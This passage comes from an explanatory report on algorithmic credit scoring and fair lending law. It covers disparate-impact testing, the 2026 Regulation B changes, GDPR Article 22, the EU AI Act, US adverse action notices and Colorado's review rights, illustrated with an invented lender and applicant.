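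They then trained the model with a penalty for that difference. This is one of the few recent lending studies to report results before and after a remedy. When they treated each change as independent, the gap between women and men shrank by more than half, with a modest effect on predictions and broadly stable losses. When they allowed one change to affect another, as when a higher income lowers an applicant's debt-to-income ratio, the gap fell by more than 90 percent, but predictions worsened more and losses rose. The lender's return on capital fell in both versions but stayed positive.

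The study covers one kind of loan and compares only women and men. Its measure also depends on how the researchers weigh a change in income against a change in debt, and people differ in which of these they can manage. A lender could still easily adopt the idea. Tarnbrook, for example, could have equal approval rates even if the women it refuses fall an average of 30 points below the cut-off and the men 15. The remedy is harder to copy because its penalty uses each borrower's sex during training, which many American lenders' lawyers would not allow.

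### Who decides in practice

Black and colleagues found a team responsible for fair lending at every regulated institution in their interviews. The team usually rates each model's risk by how directly the model affects customers, and tests the riskiest models most thoroughly. It often sorts possible inputs into a red list of forbidden ones, a yellow list of those that need more analysis, and a green list of those clearly connected with repayment.

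Many lenders keep the people who build models away from data on race. One engineer said that testers would find a disparity and tell the builders to change the model without showing them the analysis, so the builders didn't know what to change. At one institution, the builders can use an automatic tool that estimates bias without revealing anybody's race, but only a limited number of times, because the lender fears that 150 attempts would let them infer the hidden data. Some firms now let the builders run the tests themselves once they have settled on their best-performing model, which avoids much of the delay of separate testing.

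Business managers make the final choice. An executive may reject the fair lending team's advice, keep the original model and accept the legal risk. Managers also decide, usually case by case, how much accuracy they will give up for a less discriminatory alternative, and several lenders tolerated no loss.

Some of the resistance has no statistical basis. One vendor complained of modellers who treated a change of 0.000001 in the AUC as meaningful. Tarnbrook's 6,000 test loans contain about 300 defaults, which makes 1.7 million pairs of a good loan and a default. A change of that size would alter the net number of pairs ranked correctly by about two. Another vendor pointed out that the same lenders let a model's performance slip by 2.5 or 5 percent before they retrain it. A lender that accepts such a loss through neglect has a weak case for refusing a smaller loss that would narrow the gap between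 groups.

Practice varied widely. One engineer's firm searched as many alternative models as its budget allowed. One lawyer's bank often didn't test ordinary credit models, because it thought their inputs were standard and wasn't sure what it would change. Others did enough to produce a convincing memo for the regulator. Almost everybody agreed that the prospect of a visit from government examiners drove the work. They worried much less about lawsuits.

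The interviews can't show how common each practice is. The researchers recruited people partly through their own contacts, spoke to nobody at smaller institutions, and relied on what people were willing to say about sensitive work. They also did the interviews before the main federal changes of 2026, so the findings describe the system before its strongest motive weakened.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

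Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, stated from 1977 that Congress had intended an "effects test", another name for disparate impact, to apply to credit. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) replaced that statement with one saying that the Act does not provide for the test, and the change took effect in July (*Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, 2026). Neutral criteria remain unlawful if a lender designs or applies them as intentional proxies for a protected characteristic. Venable, a law firm, calls the rule the most significant change since the regulation began (*CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026).

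The Bureau's main reason is the wording of the Act, which forbids a lender to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and the other characteristics. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under other laws whose text refers to the effects of an action, such as the Fair Housing Act, which covers conduct that would "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The credit law has no such phrase. The Federal Reserve relied on committee reports from 1976 when it wrote the old rule, but the Bureau considers them too weak to support a form of liability that the text doesn't mention.

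The Bureau also argued that lenders afraid of liability might start to balance their approvals by race, which it thinks would raise constitutional problems, or might give up new methods that could widen access to credit. In April 2025, President Trump had also ordered agencies to abandon disparate impact wherever the law allowed.

Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change. The best legal objection is that the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act's section on property loans covers disparate impact, even though that section forbids discrimination in much the same words as the credit law and has no phrase about effects. The Bureau answers that the section is next to an exemption for property valuers that would be pointless without such liability, and that the credit law has no similar exemption. That is a real difference, but opponents can reply that the Senate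 committee explicitly told courts they could look at the effects of a lender's practices.

According to the interviews, lenders under the old rule commonly hid race from the people who built their models and often refused to give up any accuracy to narrow a gap. This doesn't rule out the claim that racial balancing happened somewhere in the market, but the lenders in this study mostly erred by doing too little to narrow gaps.

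Courts may still disagree with the Bureau. One federal appeals court has held that the credit law allows disparate-impact claims, others have assumed it without deciding, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question. Since 2024 courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. Disparate-impact claims also remain available for mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, and for other loans under some state laws. So Tarnbrook still has reasons to test its car loans, although lawyers now have to weigh those reasons against the risk that the tests will produce evidence against it. Some lenders asked the Bureau to confirm that they could keep estimating applicants' race for this purpose, but it declined to add anything to the rule.

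Federal enforcement has almost stopped. Before the rule, the CFPB had told its staff that it would not pursue cases based solely on statistics. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices many lenders that aren't banks, has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). Many lenders searched for alternatives mainly because of examiners, so they may search less even where the legal duty remains.

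On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued in the federal court in Massachusetts to overturn the new rule. According to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), they challenge three changes: the removal of disparate impact, new limits on programmes for underserved groups, and a narrower ban on discouraging people from applying. The old ban covered practices that could put off a reasonable person, while the new one covers only statements that would make such a person expect a refusal or worse terms because of a protected characteristic. The narrower ban also matters for measurement, because comparisons of refusal rates leave out people who never apply.

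### Special purpose credit programmes

Credit law used to give lenders one clear way to apply different standards to a disadvantaged group, the special purpose credit programme. Such a programme lends to a defined class of people who would otherwise be refused or get worse terms. Under the old Regulation B, a company could limit the programme to people of a particular race or sex if it had a written plan that showed the need and set out the rules.

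Since July 2026, for-profit lenders may not use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for a special-purpose credit programme. They may still use another protected characteristic, such as age or religion, but must have evidence that each borrower, because of that characteristic, would not get the credit without the programme. NCLC, a consumer group, concludes in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that this practically eliminates for-profit programmes for historically underserved groups.

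The government also stopped encouraging the programmes. In June 2026 the CFPB cancelled a 2020 advisory opinion that Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines* describes as a road map for lenders. *CFPB rescinds 2020 advisory opinion affecting SPCP offerings* (Lee, 2026) reports that the stated aim was to remove potentially confusing language. In August seven federal agencies rescinded 2022 guidance that had encouraged the programmes, according to *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance* (Volkova, 2026). *Banks ended aid to minority borrowers before official ban* (Place, 2026) reports that some banks had already closed theirs.

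A lender can still base a programme on an obstacle applicants face, such as a short credit history, instead of on their group. Tarnbrook could offer $1,000 loans to anyone with less than two years of credit history, whatever their race, and use the repayments to learn which borrowers are good risks. The loans would reach more people in groups where short histories are common, but would not help members of those groups who have long histories and low scores for other reasons.

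### The Massachusetts settlement with Earnest

State officials have pursued the kind of case that federal agencies are abandoning. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general, Andrea Joy Campbell, announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, which makes and refinances student loans. Her office alleged that Earnest's scoring model used the cohort default rate, the share of a college's former students who default on their federal loans. According to the office, Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than white ones to have attended colleges with high default rates, so the model penalised them more often.

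The college's default rate resembles the district in Tarnbrook's old records. Two graduates with the same income, debts and payment history would score differently if their former classmates had repaid at different rates. The college's rate may still have predicted default, but under disparate impact the lender also has to consider whether it could have predicted default about as well without using that rate.

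The office also alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact, had trained one on its underwriters' discretionary decisions, and had used another rule that automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status. No court ruled on the allegations. In the settlement, Earnest agreed to set up fair lending tests, risk assessments and internal controls for its models, and to report to the attorney general on its compliance.

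## Meeting the legal rules on human involvement and reasons

Tests for discrimination compare groups, so a refused applicant can't run them on his own case. Other laws give each applicant individual rights. They limit when a machine may refuse him and require the lender to explain its decision, and some require a person to hear his reply.

An invented applicant, scored with Tarnbrook's invented figures, shows how these rules work. He drives a van for the same bakery as the woman in the earlier examples, and he also got his wages three weeks late and missed two payments. He asks Tarnbrook for $6,000. His credit file is 18 months old, he has had the job for three years and he uses half of his card limits, so he scores 533. The referral band starts at 545, so the system refuses him within seconds and no officer telephones the bakery. Without the two missed payments he would have scored 577,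 and the file would have gone to an officer with a recommendation to approve.

He did pay late twice, so his record is accurate and a right to correct wrong data doesn't help him. He needs somebody to hear his explanation, and whether he has a right to that depends on where he lives.

### When the score counts as the decision

Suppose first that Tarnbrook lends in Germany. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, covers decisions based "solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so Article 22 applies to the driver's case.

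A lender that buys its score from a credit bureau might hope that the rule applies to neither company, since the bureau only calculates the score and the bank's employee only reads it. SCHUFA, the main German credit bureau, relied on this division of roles after a bank refused a loan to a woman called OQ in the court papers. When she asked how it had scored her, SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the inputs and their weights secret, and said that its customers made the decisions. The bank couldn't have explained the score either, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

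In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. This was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22 of the GDPR, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The Court also read the article as a prohibition in principle, so a person doesn't have to invoke it, as the law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*.

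The judges did not say how much reliance on a score counts as strong. They worked from the German court's finding that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. If Tarnbrook refused everybody below a certain SCHUFA score, SCHUFA would have made those decisions, but if the SCHUFA score were one of ten items on Tarnbrook's own scorecard, Tarnbrook's total score would be the decision.

The ruling concerned two separate companies, but the same reasoning is relevant when officers sign off on their own system's recommendations. Tarnbrook's officers approved 150 of the 600 referred applicants who scored below the cut-off, or one in four, so they had a real part in the outcome. If they had approved only six, the lender would struggle to argue that the officers had made any decisions.

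The prohibition has three exceptions. A lender may automate the decision if that is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the applicant explicitly consents. Necessity is hard to show when a person could make the decision in 20 minutes, and consent is valid only if the applicant could refuse and still have his application considered. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the lender must let the applicant ask for a person to intervene, give his point of view and contest the decision. The driver could then send the payroll letter, and the person reviewing his case would have to read it.

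EU consumer credit law gives the applicant a similar right even if an officer's signature takes the decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. Under the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, the right arises whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data. The applicant can ask for a clear explanation, state his own view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision.

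### What a European lender has to explain

The GDPR also gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. A dispute over a phone contract worth €10 a month settled what that means. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a contract because of an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. She asked how the agency had made the assessment. According to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, the Vienna administrative court thought she should receive at least the data that went into each factor, the formula behind the score and the value the formula had given her on each factor.

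*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, states that the explanation has to let the person understand the decision and challenge it. A complex formula isn't enough, because most people can't read one. The agency has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. The judges suggested that it could do so by explaining how far different data would have changed the result.

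Tarnbrook can give the driver an explanation of that kind from its scorecard.

| What would be different (invented) | His score | What would have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 533 | The system refuses |
| Over five years in the job | 542 | The system refuses |
| A credit file more than two years old | 550 | An officer reviews |
| Under 30% of card limits in use | 551 | An officer reviews |
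| One late payment instead of two | 553 | An officer reviews |
| No late payments | 577 | An officer reviews, with approval recommended |

He can see from the table that most of the points he lost were for late payments, so the payroll letter is worth sending. He can also see that his file will be two years old in six months, which would get him a review even if nobody accepted the letter.

Companies often respond to requests for an explanation by claiming trade secrets. Under the 2025 judgment, a company that wants to withhold something has to show it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest against the applicant's. National law can't automatically put the company's interest first.

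### What the AI Act adds from December 2027

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act classes AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, except systems for detecting fraud. The Act's duties for such systems were due to start in August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, postponed them. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the uses given more time. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the start date in the Act's new Article 113 as 2 December 2027.

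From then on, anyone who builds a credit-scoring system must manage its risks, check its training data for bias, keep logs and document how it works. Article 14 requires builders to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also requires builders to keep overseers aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the lender using the system to assign overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. A lender like Tarnbrook, which builds its own card, has both sets of duties.

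The AI Act does not require a person to look at the driver's file. Oversight under Article 14 can consist of one analyst who checks the refusal rate every morning and can switch the system off. Tarnbrook could therefore comply fully with the Act and still refuse him by machine alone, and Article 22 of the GDPR would then govern the refusal. Lenders need to treat the two articles as separate requirements.

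Article 86 gives him a more direct right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. It covers only high-risk systems, so he can't count on it before the new date.

A hand-built scorecard may fall outside the Act altogether. The law covers software that infers how to produce its output, and lawyers disagree about whether adding up points from a table qualifies, which is the question in the title of Poretschkin and Naeven's paper. Article 22 has no such gap because it applies to any automated processing of personal data, including simple arithmetic.

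### Britain's looser rule

If the driver lives in Britain, Tarnbrook may refuse him automatically without first finding an exception. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. The old prohibition survives mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or religion. For other data, a lender needs an ordinary legal basis, and it must tell the applicant about the decision and let him make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

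A lender that scores bank transactions may see sensitive data, such as payments to a church or a clinic. If a decision relies on them, the stricter rule for such data applies.

The British text is also the most explicit about what "solely automated" means. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far profiling produced the decision. A signature alone is therefore not enough. Ministers can define meaningful involvement further by regulation.

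The driver has much the same remedy in both places after the system refuses him, but Britain no longer requires lenders to justify automating the decision in the first place.

### Specific reasons under American law

Federal law in the United States doesn't give the driver a right to a human decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act does entitle him to reasons for a refusal, whether a formula or an officer made it. Tarnbrook must notify him of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and it must either state the specific principal reasons or tell him that he can ask for them. Under Regulation B, it isn't enough to say that he failed to meet the lender's internal standards or that his score was too low.

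A scorecard makes the reasons for a refusal easy to find. Analysts compare the applicant's points on each fact with a benchmark and list the facts on which he fell furthest short. The official commentary to Regulation B accepts as a benchmark either the average points of people who scored at or just above the cut-off or the average points of all applicants. Some lenders instead use the maximum points available for each fact, which can produce a different list.

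| Fact about the driver (invented) | His points | Short of applicants just above the cut-off | Short of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two late payments | −33 | 25 | 44 |
| Credit file under 2 years old | −16 | 11 | 24 |
| Half of card limits in use | −4 | 0 | 18 |
| Three years in the job | −1 | 0 | 9 |

Comparing the applicant with people Tarnbrook only just approved gives two reasons for his denial. Comparing him with a perfect applicant gives four, but two are misleading because he did slightly better on them than people who got the loan. A notice that mentioned his card limits could lead him to pay down a balance that was not why he was denied.

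American lenders can still give much less detailed reasons than the Court of Justice has in mind. Under the commentary, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of credit history" is enough. Tarnbrook doesn't have to tell him that 12 more points would have sent his case to an officer.

A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies because Tarnbrook used his credit file. The notice must name the bureau and tell him that he can get a free copy of the file and dispute errors in it. If a dispute doesn't settle the matter, he can add a short statement about the late wages to the file. Scorecards don't use these statements, so adding one only helps if a person reads the file.

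### Reasons from a model without points

Boosted trees make this harder because the effect of one fact depends on the others. Suppose Tarnbrook's tree model, converted to the same scale, gives these scores to four applicants who are otherwise identical.

| What the file shows (invented) | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither problem | 600 |
| Late payments only | 580 |
| A short file only | 590 |
| Late payments and a short file | 530 |

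The fourth applicant is 70 points down, and the analysts have to divide those points between late payments and a short credit file. If they introduce the late payments first, these account for 20 points and the short file for the other 50. If they introduce the short file first, it accounts for 10 points and the late payments for 60. Both calculations are correct, but the notice would give the short file as the main reason under the first and the late payments under the second.

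The usual answer is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a team's winnings among its players. It averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors can be counted. The late payments get (20 + 60) ÷ 2, or 40 points, and the short file gets (10 + 50) ÷ 2, or 30. The shares add up to 70, and the method gives the same answer every time.

On a tree model, the points assigned to each fact don't tell the applicant what would have changed his result. Removing his late payments would raise his score by 60 points, and without them a short file lowers it by only 10. Either removing the late payments or lengthening the file would be enough to lift him above the cut-off of 565. On a scorecard, the points he loses for a fact are the points he would regain without it. A lender using a tree model needs two calculations, one to rank the reasons for an American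 notice and another to answer a European applicant who asks what would have made a difference.

Overlapping inputs cause a less obvious error. If a model uses three separate fields on late payments and each lowers the score by 15 points, a short credit history that lowers it by 20 will be listed as the main reason, even though late payments lowered it by 45 in total. Lenders can avoid this by adding up the points lost on related fields before they rank the reasons.

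A lender must give specific reasons even when its model is hard to interpret. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, in National Mortgage Professional, reports that a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau circular makes clear that "proprietary or 'uninterpretable' models do not excuse compliance". A lender shouldn't base its case on the circular itself, because the Bureau can withdraw guidance at any time and withdrew dozens of documents in May 2025. The duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it would remain even if the Bureau withdrew every circular about it.

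### What the bank regulators now expect

National banks now get less detailed guidance from their supervisor, the OCC, than they did a year ago. In April 2026, joint guidance replaced the OCC's 1997 advice. The OCC expects the new guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions on their own).

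The OCC filled part of that gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The title is misleading because, following an executive order that autumn, the agency uses "super intelligence" for everything the law used to call artificial intelligence. The framework covers credit decisions among other uses, but in a footnote the OCC keeps ordinary models under the April guidance and says the new framework is more applicable to generative and agentic systems. A bank's scorecard therefore comes under the April guidance, while the language model that drafts its loan memos comes under the new framework.

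The framework distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves an output before it is used, from a human on the loop, who monitors the system and can step in. Examiners are to expect more control where a failure would do more damage, however simple the technology. But most of the framework's sentences describe what a bank "may" do, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) confirms that it creates no enforceable requirement. The framework does note that opaque systems can make an outcome harder to explain.

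Better Markets, a group that campaigns for tougher financial regulation, thinks this is far too weak. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group complains that the framework doesn't address AI that rejects creditworthy people without a clear reason, and it wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI. The complaint fairly describes the framework, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act already requires most of what the guarantee would provide. Applicants lack an examiner who checks whether the stated reasons are the true ones.

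The group's other complaint, that the OCC is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate risk, is justified. The OCC tells examiners in the framework's summary that banks needn't define a separate appetite for AI risk, but suggests in a later part that boards may set one.

### Colorado's right to a second look

From 1 January 2027, Colorado gives rejected loan applicants more protection than federal law does. The state passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. According to the official summary of the new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the lender must describe in plain language, within 30 days of a refusal, the part the technology played. The applicant can ask for their data, have factual errors corrected, and request meaningful human review and reconsideration.

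The law applies whenever a tool "materially influences" a decision. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that this means the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Tarnbrook's referral band is therefore inside the law, since its officers start from the score, and adding a signature doesn't exempt the lender. Zweifel-Keegan also notes that applicants can have the facts behind scores and predictions corrected, but not the scores and predictions themselves, so the driver again depends on the review.

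A lender owes a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", according to IRMI, an insurance and risk publisher. A 20-minute review of the driver's case costs Tarnbrook about $13, and a customer with 577 points brings an expected profit of $186, so Tarnbrook would find it hard to argue that the review is unreasonable. A lender of $300 loans could make that argument more easily.

The attorney general's draft rules of August 2026 went further than the statute on explanations. The law firm Fisher Phillips (2026) says they would have made companies give specific principal reasons, disclose the actual score if it drove the outcome, and identify any inference and the data behind it. The state has since adopted final rules. *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that they extend to decisions about existing loans and spell out when a company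 can decline a request for human review, so a lender has to work from the adopted text rather than summaries of the draft.

Lenders say they can't be ready in time. In September the trade body AFSA (2026) said the easiest route was to send the existing federal notice with a separate Colorado disclosure, but warned that even this requires new text, system changes and staff training. Human review also requires qualified reviewers with access to the primary evidence. The attorney general responded to requests for more time by promising to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that such a promise doesn't bind anyone later.

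The act puts limited pressure on companies. Until 2030 the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, and the act gives applicants no new right to sue. The AI company xAI has challenged the act, so a court could also delay its start, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes.

### Whether requiring a human protects the applicant

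The driver's file illustrates the case for these rules. His record is accurate and his score is added up correctly, but the refusal is probably a mistake, and only a person who hears about the payroll can find that out. Anyone who has to explain the refusal to him also has a reason to keep the score explainable.

The opposing argument is that requiring human involvement mostly protects the scoring system. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, made this argument in 2022 after reviewing 41 policies on human oversight. He concluded that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies then make faulty systems look legitimate and let the institutions using them avoid blame. He wants agencies to justify the algorithm first, and to show by experiment that the proposed oversight works before relying on it.

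This could happen under Article 22 at Tarnbrook, whose system refuses 2,500 people a year. Properly reviewing every refusal would take 833 hours a year and cost about $33,000, while a 90-second signature on each would take 63 hours and cost $2,500. If regulators accepted the signature as human involvement, Article 22's prohibition would no longer apply. The driver could still ask for a review under the Consumer Credit Directive, but Tarnbrook would not have to show that one of the exceptions allowed it to automate the decision. In the experiments described earlier, professionals went along with discriminatory advice despite a warning, so there is little reason to think the people signing would catch many errors.

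Green's argument is therefore strong against sign-off in advance, but weaker against review that the applicant requests. An officer who checks 2,500 refusals mostly rereads information the scorecard has already used. The driver's appeal, however, includes a letter that was not part of the scorecard's data, and reviewers have been shown to help when they have new facts. If one refused applicant in ten appealed, careful reviews would cost Tarnbrook about $3,300 a year, a tenth of the cost of reviewing every refusal.

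Review on request helps only people who ask for it, so the reasons in the notice matter more than they seem to. If the notice lists "late payments", the driver knows which letter to send, but "insufficient score" gives him nothing to answer.

### A test for meaningful involvement

No law sets a minimum review time or a required share of changed decisions. California's new privacy rules, which also start on 1 January 2027, come closest to a checklist. As Zweifel-Keegan describes them, a reviewer counts only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. California's privacy law exempts data that federal financial privacy law already covers, so the rules will seldom govern a loan. The European data protection authorities asked for much the same in guidance they endorsed in 2018, which warned against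 human review that is only a "token gesture".

These sources cover authority and information well. The checklist leaves out time and records, but a lender needs both to show that the analysis happened.

| Condition | What the lender should be able to show | A case that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | She can approve or refuse without asking permission, and doing so doesn't cost her | Front-desk staff at German banks, who see a red signal but have no say in it |
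| Information | She sees the score, the reasons for it and the documents, and can ask for more | An officer who reads only a drafted memo |
| Time | Her workload leaves room to follow up a doubt | Ninety seconds a file |
| A record of changed decisions | Each review leaves the recommendation, the outcome and the reason | A year of signatures with no changes and no explanation |

A lender should require all four, because meeting one can hide the absence of another. An officer with full authority to change decisions, for example, won't have time to use it while reviewing 300 files a day. Only the record can be checked afterwards by an outsider. A low rate of changed decisions in the record proves nothing by itself, but it counts against the lender if the lender can't produce a single case in which a person's reasons prevailed.

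Tarnbrook should keep separate figures for the referral band and for appeals. Its officers change 22 percent of recommendations in the band, which would look healthy in an inspection. If they also turned down all 250 appeals, the combined rate would still be 19 percent, and it would not show that nobody had read the driver's letter.
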